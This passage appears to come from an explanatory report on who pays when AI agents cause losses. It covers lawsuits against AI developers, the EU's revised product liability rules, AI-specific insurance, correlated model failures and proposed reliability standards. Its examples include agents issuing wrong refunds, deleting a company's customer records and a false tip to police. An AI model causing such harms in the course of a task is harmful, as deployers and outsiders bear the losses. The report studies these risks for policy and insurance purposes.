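Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups are using the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the false tip to the Philadelphia police as one example. The groups want a court order against the companies' practices, so the suit would not compensate anyone for past losses.

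Florida has gone further, with claims against OpenAI that include negligence and *strict liability*, as ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm caused by its defective product even if it took reasonable care. The suit concerns conversations with ChatGPT, not actions by agents. But if a court accepts that a chatbot is a product for this purpose, people harmed by agents will be able to make the same argument.

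### The EU's new product liability rules

In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, and it explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software supplied online. The victim doesn't have to prove negligence. A court can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and the case is so technically complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. Contract terms can't exclude or cap this liability. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

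However, the directive lets individuals claim only for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the wrong refund or the unwanted printer. A manufacturer might be liable if its agent deleted a family's photographs, but would not be if it deleted a company's customer database. Most of the business losses that agents cause therefore remain under national contract and negligence law.

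### What insurance covers

A deployer can buy insurance for losses that it can't pass to a developer, but insurers are cautious. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) lists insurers, courts and regulators as leaving businesses to pay for their chatbots' invented answers. Ordinary business liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so it would often not cover a wrong refund. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, also introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI.

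Some policies are specific to AI. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays when a system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% at the assessment to 85% later, the policy could cover the resulting losses. It would not cover losses from the original 5% of errors, which the deployer should have expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, instead links cover to an audit of the agent against the company's own standard.

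Both approaches require evidence about the particular agent before the policy starts. A deployer with complete logs, a measured error rate and enforced limits on refunds can give an insurer a basis for setting a premium. Frequent small failures are easier to insure than rare severe ones, which may not appear in a year of logs.

### Why correlated failures are hard to insure

Insurance works when losses are mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. It can expect about 100 losses a year, totaling about $10 million. If the losses are independent, the total will stay below about $13 million in all but one year in a thousand, so modest reserves are enough.

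Now suppose that all 10,000 deployers use the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update harms all of them. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but it now comes from a $1 billion loss that happens on average once every 100 years. To survive such a year, an insurer would need access to about $1 billion. If investors charged 8% a year to keep that money available, it would cost $80 million a year, eight times the expected loss. Each deployer would have to pay about $9,000 a year to insure against an average loss of $1,000.

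Real losses fall between these extremes, since a faulty update would affect some deployers more than others. An insurer can cap its total payout for any one event, but deployers then lose protection when they most need it. The insurer can also limit how many of its clients use the same model. That helps only if models from different developers fail at different times, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Researchers at Princeton found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had similar reliability scores, which suggests common weaknesses but doesn't show that the models would fail at the same time.

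Guardrails that do not depend on the model can reduce this correlation. If each of the 10,000 deployers caps its agent's losses at $5,000, the worst year costs $50 million instead of $1 billion. An insurer therefore has good reason to require such caps.

### Minimum standards for agents

Insurers and courts need a way to decide whether an agent was reliable enough for its job. The United States has no general minimum standard for reliability. In 2026, NIST, the federal standards institute, issued draft guidance on testing language models with benchmarks, including how to choose tests, run them, and report the results. The guidance is voluntary and mainly concerns capability. NIST also asked the public for advice on the security of agents, including cases where a model that nobody has tampered with still does damage.

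In reply to both, the Princeton researchers argued for minimum reliability scores before deployment. The minimum would depend on the use, so a customer-service agent that handles money would need higher consistency and safety scores than an internal research assistant. They modeled this on aircraft certification, which sets stricter targets for systems whose failure would do more harm. IEC 61508, a widely used industrial safety standard, has a similar scale. At its lowest level, an emergency shutdown system may fail up to one time in ten when needed, but at the highest level it must fail less than once in 10,000 times.

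The Princeton team does not propose specific numbers for agents, and choosing them would be difficult. Checking a limit on very rare severe failures would take tens of thousands of runs, and a model update could make the result obsolete. Princeton University also warned NIST about wrong answer keys, which could make a good agent fail a strict minimum.

Companies could also game a minimum score. A developer could train a model on the public test tasks, and a deployer could choose easy tasks for its trial. Keeping test tasks private and publishing full records of the runs would both make this harder. The Princeton researchers support publishing the records because outsiders could then check how an agent reached its results.

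Their other proposal is harder to game because it relies on what happens after launch. The researchers want an anonymous reporting system for agent failures, like the one aviation crews use to report errors. Each report would record whether the failure was one of consistency, robustness, predictability or safety. The system would miss silent failures, but it could show that an agent with excellent test scores was causing losses in use, and an insurer could then charge more to cover it.

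### Whether developers should be strictly liable

One argument for making developers pay regardless of fault is that they control the model. Suppose a flaw costs each of 10,000 deployers $5,000 a year, or $50 million in total, and the developer could fix it for $2 million. No single deployer would spend $2 million to save $5,000 a year. The developer might fix the flaw to keep its customers, but they have little reason to leave if they haven't traced their losses to the model or if rival models have the same flaw. If the developer had to pay the $50 million, it would fix the flaw to save money.

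Strict liability would also spare victims from having to prove negligence, which requires evidence that the developer holds. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", though OpenAI's account of how open it has been contradicts this. If a state attorney general has trouble getting such evidence, a small car-rental company would probably have more.

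The main argument for leaving losses with deployers is that they can see risks developers can't. A developer doesn't know whether a deletion command will remove test files or a company's only customer records, but the deployer can find out and restrict access. If the developer had to cover every loss, an airline would have no financial reason to cap the refunds its agent can issue. Developers would raise their prices to cover these claims, so careful deployers would help pay for losses caused by careless ones, and some developers might refuse to serve hospitals or banks at all. Large deployers can also negotiate better terms or buy a different product.

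Courts can reduce this problem by dividing the loss between the parties. Many legal systems already cut a victim's compensation if the victim failed to take reasonable precautions. An airline that set no cap on the refunds its agent could issue might then recover only part of its loss from the developer, so it would still have a reason to set one. But courts would have to judge what precautions were reasonable for a technology that changes every few months, and small claims would rarely justify the cost of doing so.

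The argument for strict developer liability is strongest when agents harm outsiders during the developer's own tests, because there is no separate deployer to take precautions and the victim never chose the risk. The argument is weaker when an airline's agent issues wrong refunds, because the airline chose the task, set the permissions and kept the savings. But a deployer can take sensible precautions only if it knows how the agent tends to fail, so leaving the loss with deployers makes more sense if developers have to disclose the failures they know about. Individual consumers have the weakest position under current terms. They cannot inspect the model or negotiate the contract, and a $100 liability cap gives the developer almost no reason to prevent their larger losses.
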